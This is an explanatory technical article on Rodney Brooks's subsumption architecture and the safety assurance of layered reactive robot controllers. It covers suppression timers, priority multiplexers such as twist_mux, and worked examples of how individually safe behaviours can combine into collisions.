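# Subsumption architecture and the safety assurance of layered reactive robot control

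## What is a subsumption architecture, and what does assuring it mean?

A subsumption architecture organises a robot's control software into layers of simple modules that all run at the same time. Each module links sensors to motors for one purpose, such as avoiding obstacles or wandering around a room. A higher layer can override a lower one by replacing the lower layer's signals with its own. Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), devised the scheme in the mid-1980s. Brooks (1985) first described it in a laboratory memo, *A Robust Layered Control System for a Mobile Robot*, and tried it on a simulated robot. The journal paper of the same title, Brooks (1986), added a physical robot about 17 inches across with a ring of twelve sonar sensors.

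Most builders of mobile robots at the time divided control into stages: sensing the surroundings, turning the readings into a model of the world, planning, carrying out the plan, and driving the motors. Roboticists call this chain sense-plan-act. The robot cannot move until every stage exists, and an engineer who changes one stage must either keep its interfaces fixed or change the neighbouring stages too.

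Brooks divided the control problem by task. One layer of the controller keeps the robot from hitting things, handling everything from sonar input to wheel movement. Another makes the robot wander, and another sends it towards distant places. Each layer does only the sensing and calculation its task needs, and the layers do not depend on one central model of the world. Brooks chose this design partly because a robot has several goals whose importance shifts. His example was a robot inspecting a railway line. When a train comes, getting off the rails matters far more than inspecting the last ten ties, but the robot still has to keep its balance while it moves. He also remarked that projects using the older approach tended to end before they dealt with moving obstacles, whereas his robot handled them in its lowest layer.

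### Levels of competence

Brooks called the target for each slice a level of competence, and he listed eight of them:

0. Avoid contact with objects, moving or stationary.
1. Wander about without hitting things.
2. Explore, by picking out distant places that look reachable and heading for them.
3. Build a map and plan routes between places.
4. Notice changes in the static surroundings.
5. Reason about the world as a set of identifiable objects, and do tasks with some of them.
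6. Make and carry out plans that change the world in a desirable way.
7. Reason about how objects behave, and adjust plans to suit.

Each level includes the ones below it, so a robot that explores should still avoid contact. By 1986 Brooks had built levels 0 and 1 and part of level 2, with a sonar routine in place of unfinished stereo vision.

A behaviour is a control module that maps sensor readings to commands to perform one task. *Elephants Don't Play Chess* (Brooks, 1990) describes two converted toy cars, Tom and Jerry, with a behaviour that steered them towards any moving object in front. A layer is a group of behaviours that adds one externally visible ability to the robot. In the 1986 controller, one module issued a new heading every ten seconds or so, and another adjusted that heading to avoid obstacles. These two modules, added on top of level 0, let the robot wander without collisions.

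Reactive control chooses each action from current or very recent sensor readings, without a plan. Herbert, an MIT robot that took empty soda cans from people's desks, had a reflex that closed its hand whenever something broke an infrared beam between the fingers, whether the arm had found the can or a person had put it there. Levels 3, 6 and 7 of Brooks's list are not reactive in this sense, because they call for maps or plans. Because all the behaviours run at once and several may command the same wheels, the controller also needs arbitration, a rule that decides which command reaches the motors.

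### Debug a layer, then leave it alone

In Brooks's procedure, the engineer builds a complete controller for level 0, debugs it thoroughly and never alters it again. The engineer then adds the next layer on top. This layer can read level 0's data and sometimes replace its signals, while level 0 keeps running as before.

He claimed that this procedure makes a robot robust, partly because different layers can use different sensors and partly because a higher layer can override a lower one only by actively sending replacement signals. If the higher layer crashes or runs late, the replacements stop, the lower layer's commands get through again, and the robot falls back to simpler but still sensible behavior. This argument does not cover a higher layer that keeps sending bad commands on time.

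The claim of testability is about the order in which engineers build the layers. They have a working robot from the first layer on, and can remove the layers above any level and still have a complete controller. The best example is Genghis, a one-kilogram, six-legged walking robot. Its designers made it stand, then walk, then comply with rough ground, then lift its legs over obstacles. According to Brooks, each step only added to the existing network and never changed it.

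Brooks had little evidence of safety in 1986. The physical robot had spent a few hours wandering around a laboratory and a machine room without hitting anything. Brooks noted that the moving obstacles had "been careful to move slowly", and that a fast object or a very cluttered room could cause a collision. The simulation included sonar noise and errors of up to 5 percent in each turn or forward movement, which is a decent check that the controller tolerates error. Brooks was showing that the approach worked at all. He did not estimate how often the robot would fail, and these tests don't establish a failure rate.

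### Hazards, safety and liveness

A hazard is a state of the robot and its surroundings that can lead to harm. The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018), a manual for one method of hazard analysis, defines a hazard more strictly as a system state that will lead to a loss under some worst-case set of surrounding conditions. A failed brake is therefore a cause of a hazard, not a hazard itself. An aircraft in flight is not a hazard either, although flight can end in a crash, because aircraft have to fly. For a wheeled robot, being closer to a person than its stopping distance is a hazard, and a dead sonar is one possible cause. The robot's motion alone is neither a hazard nor a cause of one.

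Once the hazard is stated, an engineer can make two kinds of claim about the robot, called safety properties and liveness properties. These terms come from Lamport (1977), *Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs*. A safety property is a claim that something will not happen, and a liveness property is a claim that something must happen. For the robot, the safety property that matters is that it never enters a given hazardous state, such as one in which it can no longer stop before reaching a person. A liveness property is that it eventually achieves its task, such as reaching its charging dock.

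Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, made the distinction exact. They treat a run of a system as an infinite sequence of states, σ, and a property P as a set of such sequences. Write σᵢ for the first i states of a run, α for any finite beginning, and β for any infinite continuation. Then:

- P is a safety property if, whenever σ is not in P, there is some i such that σᵢβ is not in P for every β.
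- P is a liveness property if, for every α, there is some β such that αβ is in P.

A violation of safety, such as a collision five minutes into a run, happens at an identifiable moment, and nothing afterwards can repair it. A violation of liveness has no such moment, because a robot that has not docked after five hours might still dock in the sixth. No finite test can therefore show that "eventually docks" is false. Engineers usually get round this by setting a deadline. "Docks within ten minutes" is formally a safety property, since the end of the tenth minute is an identifiable moment of failure. The formal sense of safety is thus wider than the everyday one and covers any requirement that something never happen, whether or not it would cause harm.

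Alpern and Schneider also proved that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. A customer's requirements for a robot can be split this way. For example, in "reach the dock without hitting anyone", reaching the dock is a liveness property and not hitting anyone is a safety property.

Neither half implies the other. A robot parked in an empty corner never drives into anyone, but it does nothing useful. A robot that drives straight to its dock at full speed always arrives, but it hits anyone in its path. Brooks's robot gave milder examples of the first case. Under level 0 alone, it found a large empty space and stayed there until something approached. Under level 2, a sonar error could place its goal behind a wall, and it would then come to rest where the pull of the goal and the push of the wall nearly cancelled out. It stayed there, safe but stuck, until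 another module detected that it was idle and started a search for a new goal. Whether parking is safe also depends on the hazard, as the railway example shows.

In *A Methodology for Provably Stable Behaviour-based Intelligent Control*, Harper and Winfield write that demonstrating liveness in a safety-critical system, meaning one whose failure can cause damage, injury or death, supports no claim about its safety, and vice versa. They state that their own flight-control experiment proves liveness but not safety.

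### What a certifier would want to know

Several kinds of work support such claims. Verification determines whether a system meets its stated requirements, and validation determines whether it does what its customer needs in the place where it will work. NASA sums up verification as the question "Was the end product realized right?" and validation as "Was the right end product realized?" *Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Fisher, Mascardi and colleagues, 2020) defines certification as an independent body's determination of whether a system complies with regulations. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use and setting.

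Suppose the only requirement on a robot is that it stop for anything its sonars detect. It can pass verification and still run into a low object lying under the sonar beams, and that is a failure of validation. (Brooks planned to add feelers for objects at ground level.)

The individual parts of a subsumption architecture should suit this sort of scrutiny unusually well because they are small. The whole three-layer program for the robots Tom and Jerry fitted on a single logic chip with 256 gates. Harper and Winfield chose a version of the architecture for safety-critical work largely because an analyst can trace a wrong motor command back to the module that caused it, and because simple hardware has fewer ways to fail.

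The certifier wants a guarantee about the whole robot, while the designer works layer by layer. Brooks did test each new layer together with those beneath it, but the attraction of the method is that nobody has to go back to a finished layer. This leaves a gap in the argument, because a new layer can change a lower layer's effect on the wheels without changing its code. In the 1986 robot, a level 1 module replaced the motor commands of the level 0 module that moved the robot away from approaching objects. Obstacle avoidance survived because Brooks had the new module take account of the same repulsive forces, and because the level 0 reflex that halted the robot in front of an obstacle still worked. The architecture itself would equally have allowed a replacement that ignored obstacles. Brooks's statement that each level of competence includes the earlier ones is therefore an intention, and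 somebody has to show that a given robot fulfils it.

Lamport faced the same difficulty in programs made of several processes. To prove such a program safe, he attached to each point in each process a claim that should hold there, and showed that the process's own steps preserved those claims. He then had to prove separately that no step of one process could falsify a claim on which another relied. Layers that run side by side and command the same wheels need the same extra proof. Testing cannot easily replace it because, as Lamport observed, processes running at independent speeds can interleave in too many ways to test exhaustively, and Brooks's modules run without any common timing.

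Leveson and Thomas state when an engineer may analyse a system's parts separately and add up the results. The parts must operate independently, act the same alone as they do in the whole, and have no feedback loops or other indirect interactions, and it must be possible to examine their interactions in pairs. A subsumption architecture deliberately violates the independence condition. It also violates the condition on feedback, because when one layer moves the robot, it changes what every other layer senses next.

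Assurance also requires deciding exactly what to verify. Brooks called a level of competence "an informal specification" of a class of behaviours over all the environments the robot will encounter. No robot with a top speed can meet level 0 literally, since something faster can catch it. A verifiable requirement would have to fix the speed of the obstacles, the range of the sensors and the amount of clutter, and would hold only under those assumptions.

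Brooks wrote in 1990 that there was "no a priori guarantee" that useful overall behaviour would always emerge from the interaction of small units, and that the designer was relying on "expectations without hard proofs". He doubted that a formal theory would come soon. In a preamble to the 1986 paper, reprinted in a 1999 collection, he wrote that there had been "no decent mathematical analysis" of its ideas to date, as quoted by Harper and Winfield. He thought such an analysis would take very deep insights, but did not rule it out.

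More recent work on autonomous robots, layered or not, meets the same obstacle. *Grand Challenges in the Verification of Autonomous Systems* (Leahy, Asgari and colleagues, 2024) takes the rule that a vehicle should stop at least ten feet from a pedestrian. Verifying this rule requires reasoning about how the vehicle perceives the pedestrian, what it decides and how it brakes, and each of these needs its own kind of description. Leahy and colleagues judge that verification within one of them may be feasible, but that extending it to a claim about the whole system is hard. For this reason, the Assuring Autonomy International Programme at the University of York starts its safety-case guidance (current version by Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues, July 2026) from the whole system and its environment. The *Safe-ROS* architecture (2025) adds a formally verified safety supervisor to a robot's main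 controller. Its designers tested it on a single requirement, that an inspection robot in a nuclear setting stop when too close to an obstacle. They acknowledge that they have not formally established how the safety of the whole system emerges from controller and supervisor together.

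## How does one layer override another?

Brooks built each layer from modules. Each module is a finite state machine, a program that is always in one of a few named states and moves to another when something happens. He added instance variables, private storage for a number or a larger data structure. In *A Robust Layered Control System for a Mobile Robot*, each state sends a message, stores a value, chooses between two next states by testing what the module has stored or received, or waits until a message arrives or a delay runs out. No module Brooks had written needed more than eight states.

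Brooks published the whole program of one module, Avoid, which bends a heading away from obstacles. Like every module, Avoid starts in a state called NIL. It stays there until it has received both a heading and a force, which is the combined push of nearby obstacles. It then treats the heading as a pull and adds it to the force. If the resulting motion would take at least a second, Avoid turns it into a motor command and sends it. Avoid then returns to NIL, whether or not it sent a command.

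Modules communicate only by sending messages along wires. They have no shared memory or common clock, and no module within a layer directs the others. The receiving end of each wire is a buffer that holds one message. A new message overwrites the old one, whether or not the module has read it, and the sender gets no acknowledgement. Brooks wrote that messages got lost "quite often". Losing a sonar map does little harm when a fresh one follows soon after. But the newest message stays in the buffer, so a module that only tests its buffer, rather than waiting for new arrivals as Avoid does, can go on using a reading after its source has failed.

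Each module also has a reset line. Any signal on it returns the module to NIL from whatever state it was in.

### Suppression, inhibition and the number 20.0

Suppression replaces the messages going into a module. The designer connects an extra wire to the module's input, and a message on that wire enters in place of the usual messages, which are discarded for a set time afterwards. Inhibition blocks the messages coming out of a module. Any signal on an inhibiting wire stops the module's messages on that output line for a set time, without replacing them. Brooks wrote the set time, or time constant, inside a circle on his wiring diagrams. The overridden module keeps running and sending messages throughout, and receives no sign that they have stopped arriving.

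His example of a suppressing wire is one line of code:

`(defwire 1 (avoid command) ((suppress (turn command) 20.0)))`

The first 1 marks the wire as part of level 1. The wire carries Avoid's command to the command input of Turn, the level 0 module that steers the robot. There, for a period of 20.0, it suppresses the commands that normally come from Runaway, the level 0 module that moves the robot away from approaching objects.

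The paper does not give a unit for 20.0. Seconds is the natural guess, because the 1.0 in Avoid's test stands for one second and Brooks gives the interval between random headings in seconds. If so, the suppression lasts about twice as long as the gap between headings, and a steady stream of commands from Avoid might block Runaway permanently. That fits poorly with a remark from the trials that, with level 1 running, the robot tended to overshoot to places "where the Runaway module reacts". Perhaps Runaway was sending commands that had no effect, or perhaps the suppression sometimes lapsed.

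An override could lapse, depending on whether a second suppressing message restarts the timer, which Brooks left open. Trojanek (2013), in *Model-driven engineering approach to design and implementation of robot control system*, noted that Brooks had introduced his concepts informally, without defining them in detail. Trojanek's own model counts the time from the arrival of a message on the controlling wire, which suggests that each message restarts the timer. Simpson, Jacobsen and Jadud (2006), in *Mobile Robot Control*, rebuilt the mechanism in the programming language occam-pi. Their suppressor does not restart a running timer, but their inhibitor does.

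Suppose the constant is 20 seconds and Avoid sends commands at 0, 9, 18 and 27 seconds. If every message restarts the timer, Runaway's commands cannot reach Turn until 47 seconds. With the suppressor that Simpson and colleagues built, the first suppression ends at 20 seconds, and Runaway's commands reach Turn until 27 seconds, when suppression begins again. Two robots with the same wiring diagram can therefore behave differently, since only the one with this suppressor can run away from a person at 22 seconds.

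When a higher layer crashes, the robot falls back on its lower layers, as Brooks claimed, but the timer delays this until the last suppression has run out. On the 1986 robot this delay was fairly harmless because each command described a move of limited length, but such delays are one source of the hazards that arise when safe behaviours run together.

Brooks wrote little about conflicts between overriding wires. If several wires suppress the same input, they are "essentially OR-ed together", which determines when suppression happens but not which replacement signal reaches the module. Trojanek's model, from which a program generates the skeleton of a controller, adds an explicit rule that a module may intercept signals only in its own layer or a lower one. The model also labels every module with its layer, so that a tester can switch layers on and off while the robot runs.

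### One obstacle, three layers

The table lists the modules that matter when the 1986 robot meets an obstacle.

| Module | Layer | What it sends | What overrides it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonar | 0 | A map of nearby obstacles, centred on the robot | Nothing |
| Feelforce | 0 | One force, the sum of the pushes from all obstacles | Nothing |
| Runaway | 0 | A command to move away, when that force is large | Avoid, by suppression |
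| Collide | 0 | A halt signal, when something is dead ahead | Nothing |
| Turn, Forward | 0 | Commands to the motors | Nothing, though Collide can halt Forward |
| Wander | 1 | A new heading every ten seconds or so | Whenlook, by inhibition; Pathplan, by suppression |
| Avoid | 1 | A heading adjusted for obstacles | Nothing |
| Whenlook | 2 | Signals that start a search for a new goal | Nothing |
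| Pathplan | 2 | Headings towards the goal | Nothing, though Whenlook can reset it |

With only level 0 running, a robot standing in an open room moves away when a person walks towards it. Sonar filters out invalid readings from the twelve sensors and sends out a map. Feelforce treats each point on the map as pushing the robot away, with a strength inversely proportional to the square of the distance, and adds up the pushes. When the total becomes significant, Runaway sends Turn an angle and a distance. Turn rotates the robot on the spot and passes the command to Forward, which drives the robot ahead. If something appears directly in front of the robot during the drive, Collide sends a signal along Forward's halt line and the robot stops. Forward then reports how far the wheels have turned, which resets Turn for the next command. Getting clear of the person may take several moves.

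Until that reset arrives, Turn discards every command sent to it. So while the robot is rolling forward, a new sonar reading can affect the motors only through the halt line. This is true no matter how many layers the designer adds, and suppression is not the cause.

With level 1 added, Wander sends a heading to Avoid, which uses the repulsive force to bend it away from the person and sends the result to Turn. Runaway computes its own command from the same force, but the suppressor at Turn's input discards it. The robot should still steer clear of the person because Avoid accounts for that force, and it can still make an emergency stop because no higher layer has a suppressor at Forward's halt input.

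Avoid needs a heading before it can send anything. If headings stop arriving, Avoid stops sending, its suppression of Runaway expires, and Runaway steers the robot again.

In level 2, when the robot has been idle for a few seconds, Whenlook inhibits Wander so that the robot can look around from one place. It also resets Pathplan and Integrate, a module that adds up the robot's movements. If a person walks up during the search, Runaway can still move the robot away. Integrate records the displacement, so the robot can allow for it when it sets off.

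Once the search finds a corridor of free space, Pathplan sends headings to Avoid, and these suppress Wander's. If someone steps into the robot's path while it is rolling, Collide stops it. Forward's report resets Turn and, through Integrate, lets Pathplan update how much of the route remains. Pathplan then sends a new heading, and Avoid adjusts it to steer the robot around the person. Pathplan stops when the recorded movements put the robot near its goal, and it cannot detect errors caused by slipping wheels.

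Level 1 displaces Runaway's commands and level 2 displaces Wander's, but neither displaces Collide's. Brooks's language does not enforce Collide's exemption. A designer could put a suppressor on the halt line with one more line of code, and Trojanek's rule would permit it because Collide belongs to the lowest layer.

Simpson and colleagues built a robot whose protective stop is not exempt from suppression. Its first layer has a process that stops the motors when anything comes within 20 centimetres, which they describe as a protective reflex that acts whatever else the robot is doing. A second process backs the robot away from anything in front that is closer than 75 centimetres. Its commands suppress the stop commands, so the reflex does not always act. The laser scanner covers only the half-circle in front, so the robot reversed without sensing what was behind it until the team added a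 second layer that used the rear sonars.

Brooks's robot had no collisions in its trials. Under level 0, two people together could herd it almost anywhere, through doors or between rows of disk drives. Under level 2, it detoured around people who walked in front of it and still reached its original goal, even when it had to squeeze between obstacles. These are good demonstrations that the overrides work as intended.

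Most of the computation ran on a separate computer, linked to the robot by a 12-kilobit-per-second radio channel that used over half its capacity for error correction. An emergency stop presumably needed a round trip over that link. Brooks does not report what the robot did when the link failed, which any certifier would ask before accepting the halt line as a safeguard.

### Connell's silent modules

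Jonathan Connell, who designed the controller of the can-collecting robot Herbert, revised the scheme into a colony architecture. Harper and Winfield describe its modules as partial functions, which give no output for some inputs. A module sends commands only when its task applies. Otherwise, a lower-priority module can act.

Suppose the modules are numbered 1 to *n* in order of rising priority, and let *f*ᵢ(*s*) be the command, if any, that module *i* gives in situation *s*. The motors then receive *f*ₖ(*s*), where *k* is the largest number whose module gives a command in *s*. For example, a robot's first module might wander at all times, its second follow a person when the camera detects one, and its third back away when something presses the bumper. With no person in view and nothing touching the bumper, only the wandering module commands the wheels. When a person appears, the following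 module takes over, and when something presses the bumper, the third module overrides both.

In the arrangement that Harper and Winfield analyse, a suppression switch applies this rule. It passes the higher-priority signal when there is one and otherwise passes the lower-priority signal. They also describe an inhibition switch, which blocks the lower signal without replacing it, and a release switch, which lets the lower signal through only while the higher one is active. A robot may need a separate network of switches for each motor system, as the robot Herbert did.

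In Harper and Winfield's account, the switch has no time constant. An override ends when the higher module stops sending commands, so the designer must specify exactly when each module sends a command instead of how long an override lasts. If the person-following module keeps sending commands after the person has left the room, the wandering module cannot take control. A crashed bumper module sends no command, just like a working one whose bumper isn't touching anything, and the switch passes the lower command in both cases. This provides the graceful fallback Brooks wanted when a wandering module crashes, but it leaves the failure undetected when the module that backs the robot away crashes.

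Lecturers at Brown University (2010) taught subsumption as a "large nested if-else statement", which is close to Connell's version. The program tests the condition for level 3 and uses that level's control if the condition holds. Otherwise it tests level 2, then level 1, and uses level 0's control if none of the others applies. This description helps in working out which command takes effect, but it leaves out the timers, and in Brooks's robot the result depends on them.

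### Two meanings of "higher"

In the Brown version, level 0 acts only when no other level does. If level 0 is obstacle avoidance, as in Brooks's list, the robot avoids obstacles only when it has nothing else to do. Harper and Winfield's diagram also puts avoiding objects at the bottom and gives each higher layer priority, so a robot that followed either scheme literally would be dangerous.

Brooks's robot avoided this problem because "higher" meant later-built and more specific. A higher layer overrides a lower one to refine what it does. The robot's safety depends on what Avoid computes and on the halt line being left untouched, and the order of the layers does not guarantee either.

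Other writers use "priority" to mean urgency, or reverse the ranking. Francis X. Govers's textbook *Artificial Intelligence for Robotics* gives the lowest layer the highest priority. In his example, the top layer's task is to clean a room, the middle layer drives the robot around, and the bottom layer runs the motors and detects obstacles. Obstacle avoidance is at the bottom here as well, but now it overrides the layers above. When the bottom layer detects an obstacle, it interrupts them, turns the robot away and then returns control.

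People who configure real robots can be confused about which layer overrides another. *Parameters for cmd_vel_mux*, a question on a forum for robot programmers, concerns a configuration file for a program that chooses between velocity commands. The file gave a "safe reactive controller" priority 10 and the keyboard priority 7, and the poster asked whether larger numbers meant higher priority. They do in that file, so the safety controller can override a human at the keyboard.

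Readers can't interpret a claim that "the safety layer has priority" without knowing which convention the designer used, because a behaviour at the bottom of a diagram may have either the lowest priority or the highest.

### Priorities and timeouts in present-day robots

Most robot builders today do not use Brooks's wires, and many instead use the Robot Operating System (ROS), a free framework in which programs exchange messages through named channels called topics. A driving command is a message called a twist, which specifies how fast the robot should move and turn. When several programs send twists to the same robot, a program called `twist_mux` (short for "twist multiplexer") can choose which twist to pass on.

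The program *twist_mux* is in current use. ROS Index lists version 4.5.1, released in March 2026, for several editions of ROS 2, the current generation of the framework. The robot maker PAL Robotics also describes the program in its manuals.

According to the documentation on the ROS wiki, the person who sets up the robot gives each `twist_mux` input a priority from 0 to 255 and a timeout in seconds. Each time a command arrives, `twist_mux` checks which inputs have sent something within their timeout, and passes the command on unchanged if it comes from the one with the highest priority. In a test with a simulated robot on a desktop-class processor, the check added less than a millisecond of delay.

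The example in the documentation has four inputs, each with a timeout of half a second. Autonomous navigation has priority 10, a keyboard 90, and a joystick and a tablet 100 each. When someone uses the joystick, its commands override the navigation program's. Half a second after the last joystick command, navigation takes over again. A priority with a timeout works much like suppression with a time constant that every new message restarts. The example for the variant on ROS Index's *twist_mux_controller* page has the same structure, with priority 100 for manual control, 10 for autonomous control and timeouts of 0.2 seconds.

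The documentation advises against giving two inputs the same priority, although its own example gives the joystick and the tablet equal priority. The February 2026 release added warnings about invalid priorities.

The program also accepts locks, its closest equivalent to inhibition. A lock is a true-or-false signal with a priority, and it blocks the inputs ranked below it. The example uses a lock of priority 100 to pause navigation while leaving the joystick free. A lock can also have a timeout. If its source sends nothing for longer than that, the lock blocks lower-priority commands, whereas Connell's switches let them through. Blocking suits a safety signal better, but the example sets the lock timeouts to zero, which disables the timeout feature.

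`twist_mux` has two limits that matter for safety. It selects a command only when one arrives, so if every input stops sending, another part of the robot has to stop the wheels. It also does not check commands against the robot's surroundings, so a joystick command that would drive the robot into a wall has the same priority, 100, as any other joystick command.

Brooks designed his halt signal so that higher layers could not interfere with it. Designers today can do something similar by checking a command after the program has chosen it. In Nav2, the navigation software built for ROS 2, the *Collision Monitor* compares each velocity command with the latest sensor readings before the command reaches the motors. If too many obstacle points lie inside a zone around the robot, it reduces the speed or sets it to zero. Otherwise, it lets the command through. It receives the sensor data directly,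 bypassing the maps and planners that produced the command.

The documentation describes the monitor as operating "below" Nav2, meaning nearer the motors, where it has final control over the commands that pass through it. Nav2's *Using Collision Monitor* shows it between the smoothed navigation command and the final velocity command, so joystick commands that enter after that point bypass it, whatever their priority number. The documentation also warns that the monitor does not provide hard real-time safety certification, which would have to cover a guaranteed response time on suitable hardware.

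### Override or blend

All of these schemes choose one command and discard the others, but a controller can instead combine them. If module *i* commands a velocity *u*ᵢ, a blending controller sends the motors a weighted sum, *w*₁*u*₁ + *w*₂*u*₂ + …, in which the weights reflect each module's current importance. Some architectures add the vectors directly, as Harper and Winfield note, while others have modules vote on a list of possible commands. The iB2C architecture from Kaiserslautern falls between choosing and combining, since one behaviour can partially inhibit another.

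Blending modules' commands wastes less movement than letting one module override the others. Suppose a robot's goal is due north and an obstacle lies to the north-east. If an override gives the avoidance module sole control, the robot might move south-west, directly away from the obstacle, and return to its old heading once clear. A blend might steer it north-west, past the obstacle and closer to the goal.

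Combining commands can also give a worse result than following any one of them. If a pillar stands directly ahead, one module may command a turn of 30 degrees to the left and another a turn of 30 degrees to the right. Either turn would clear the pillar, but their average would send the robot straight at it. An override avoids this by picking one of the turns, provided that it does not switch back and forth between them.

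Brooks used both overriding and blending. His modules override one another, but the Avoid module adds the pull of the heading to the push of the obstacles. Blending stalled the robot when its goal lay behind a wall, and an override by the Whenlook module got it moving again.

Override helps safety assurance because every command that reaches the motors comes from one identifiable module. Checking each module's commands separately therefore covers every command the switch can output, though not the moments when it changes from one to another. A blend can produce a command that no module issued, so the checker has to examine the sum itself, over every combination of commands and weights the robot might meet.

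## Why can safe behaviours add up to an unsafe robot?

A behaviour is safe only under certain conditions, and in a layered controller the other behaviours help determine whether those conditions hold. An engineer can test an obstacle-avoidance layer for a month and never change its code, and the robot may still hit people. This can happen without any component failing, because a layer added later may change the robot's speed or position at the moment avoidance takes control.

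### A stop that always wins

Suppose a small wheeled robot has a behaviour called Stop that no other behaviour can override. Stop triggers when an obstacle is 1.0 m ahead, takes 0.2 seconds to react, and then brakes at 1 m/s². The other layers drive the robot at 1.0 m/s.

The stopping distance has two parts. During the reaction time *t* the robot keeps its speed *v* and covers a distance of *v·t*. It then brakes at the rate *a*, which takes *v/a* seconds. Its average speed while braking is *v*/2, so it covers another *v*²/(2*a*). The total distance is

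*d* = *v·t* + *v*²/(2*a*)

At 1.0 m/s, the stopping distance *d* is 0.2 + 0.5 = 0.7 m. The robot stops with 0.3 m to spare every time the engineer drives it at a wall.

Now the designer adds a delivery layer that drives at 1.5 m/s. The stopping distance becomes 0.3 + 1.125 = 1.425 m, but Stop still triggers at 1.0 m. The robot travels 0.3 m before the brakes come on, which leaves 0.7 m for braking. Its speed at the obstacle is √(*v*² − 2*as*), where *s* is the distance left for braking. This gives √(2.25 − 1.4), or about 0.92 m/s, which is nearly its old cruising speed. The robot hits the obstacle even though Stop triggered at its set distance, won the arbitration and braked as hard as before.

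To find the highest safe speed, set *d* equal to the trigger distance *D* and solve for *v*:

*v* = −*a·t* + √(*a*²*t*² + 2*aD*)

With these figures, *v* is −0.2 + √2.04, or about 1.23 m/s. Every new layer has to keep the robot within that limit, but the limit isn't written anywhere in Stop's code. Nobody needed it before, because the older layers never drove the robot close to that speed.

A new layer can cause the same accident without making the robot go any faster. Stop has the same code, priority and 1.0 m trigger in every row of the table below.

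| What the new layer does | Speed | Reaction time | Braking | Distance needed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (original robot) | 1.0 m/s | 0.2 s | 1.0 m/s² | 0.70 m | Stops 0.30 m short |
| Drives faster | 1.5 m/s | 0.2 s | 1.0 m/s² | 1.43 m | Hits at 0.92 m/s |
| Carries a heavy load | 1.0 m/s | 0.2 s | 0.6 m/s² | 1.03 m | Hits at 0.2 m/s |
| Slows the processor it shares with Stop | 1.0 m/s | 0.6 s | 1.0 m/s² | 1.10 m | Hits at 0.45 m/s |

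Brooks suggested running each new layer on its own processor, which would prevent the collision in the last row but would not address the other two.

The formula also assumes that the obstacle stands still and that the robot is not speeding up when Stop triggers. The original robot takes 1.2 seconds to stop. A person walking towards it at 1.0 m/s covers 1.2 m in that time, so Stop would have to trigger at 1.9 m to protect them. The robot was never safe in this situation, but tests against a wall could not have shown this.

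### Taking control in the wrong place

A behaviour's region of validity is the set of states from which its guarantee holds when it takes control. Stop's region contains every state in which the distance to the obstacle is at least *v·t* + *v*²/(2*a*). A robot 1.0 m from the obstacle is inside the region at 1.0 m/s but outside it at 1.5 m/s. Stop always takes over at the same distance, so whether it does so inside its region depends on the speed the other layers have chosen.

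The region where Stop works is easy to define because braking is simple physics. For most behaviours, nobody has written the region down, and it can have an odd shape. Gat's *On Three-Layer Architectures*, a chapter from NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, describes a robot called Alfred that followed walls by steering to keep the reading on a side-facing sonar steady. This works while the robot runs roughly parallel to the wall. If the robot turns too far towards the wall, the sound glances off the smooth surface as light does off a mirror and never returns to the sensor. The wall then seems very far away, so the robot turns further towards it and eventually hits it, unless a separate safety routine intervenes. An open door can have a similar effect.

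Suppose a corridor robot has a wall-following behaviour and a new layer that follows people. Someone leads the robot across the corridor and leaves through a door, and the person-following layer stops issuing commands while the robot faces the wall at a steep angle. Wall-following regains control in a state it would rarely have reached by itself. Its designer tested it thoroughly, but only from sensible starting positions.

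Alfred's wall-following behaviour included a partial remedy. It rejected any reading much longer than the last known distance to the wall, steered back to the heading the robot had at its last good reading, and stopped the robot if it travelled two metres without another good one. This helps a robot that has been following the wall continuously, but one that has just come back from following a person may have no recent good reading, or one from a different wall.

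Gat's general rule is that low-level behaviours should "fail cognizantly", meaning that each should detect when it is not doing its job so that another part of the controller can respond. Wall-following without Alfred's check breaks this rule because it treats the missing echo as information about the wall. A designer can also have a runtime monitor check the region before a behaviour takes control, if someone has worked out what the region is.

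### Muting the avoidance layer

A task layer sometimes has to override obstacle avoidance to do its job. Sonar cannot distinguish a charging dock from any other obstacle, so a robot with working avoidance will never touch its dock. The designer therefore lets the docking layer suppress avoidance during the final approach. If a toddler is sitting in front of the dock at that point, the sonar detects the child and the avoidance layer correctly commands the robot to back away, but the suppressor discards the command.

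Both the avoidance layer and the docking layer do what their designers intended. The error is the assumption that the only thing in front of a dock is the dock. That assumption exists only in the wire between the layers, so a reviewer who reads each layer's code could approve both.

A narrower override would be safer. The docking layer could tell the avoidance layer to ignore only readings that match the dock's known position and shape, so that it still reacts to everything else. This takes more work, and the avoidance layer would have to accept such a signal, which Brooks's wires do not support.

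A layer can also suppress another for longer than necessary. Suppose a warehouse robot has to push through a curtain of plastic strips, and a doorway layer suppresses avoidance for five seconds so that the robot does not back away from the plastic. At 0.5 m/s the robot is through the curtain in two seconds, then drives another 1.5 m without avoidance and could hit anything in its path. If a later layer doubles the robot's speed but the five-second constant stays the same, the robot is through in one second and drives 4 m before avoidance returns.

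Gat recommends that any information stored in a low-level behaviour should expire after a fixed time, which limits how long it can remain wrong if the world changes. Brooks's time constants satisfy this rule. They limit how long a mistaken suppression lasts, but the robot can still cause harm during that time. For a moving robot, it is more useful to limit the distance it covers before the suppression expires.

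Shortening the suppression can cause a different problem. With a time constant of one second, avoidance would resume while the robot was still among the plastic strips, and the robot would reverse out. The doorway layer would then drive it forward again.

### Cancelling out and going back and forth

Two behaviours that are each correct can also cancel each other, as the pull towards the goal and the push away from the wall did when Brooks's robot stalled. According to *A Robust Layered Control System For A Mobile Robot*, the two forces did not have to match exactly, because the Avoid module sends no heading when the resulting movement would be trivial. The robot could therefore stop anywhere the difference between the forces was too small for Avoid to send a heading.

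In Brooks's laboratory, it was good enough for the Whenlook module to start a new search after a few idle seconds. A robot that stops in front of a fire door or in the path of a forklift may need to move sooner, so the delay becomes a safety parameter that somebody has to justify.

An idle detector also fails to catch a robot stuck alternating between two behaviours. Suppose a robot's goal lies beyond a box. Goal-seeking turns the robot left, towards the goal, until the box comes into range. Avoidance then turns it right until the box is out of range, and goal-seeking turns it left again. The wheels never stop for long, so the robot never counts as idle.

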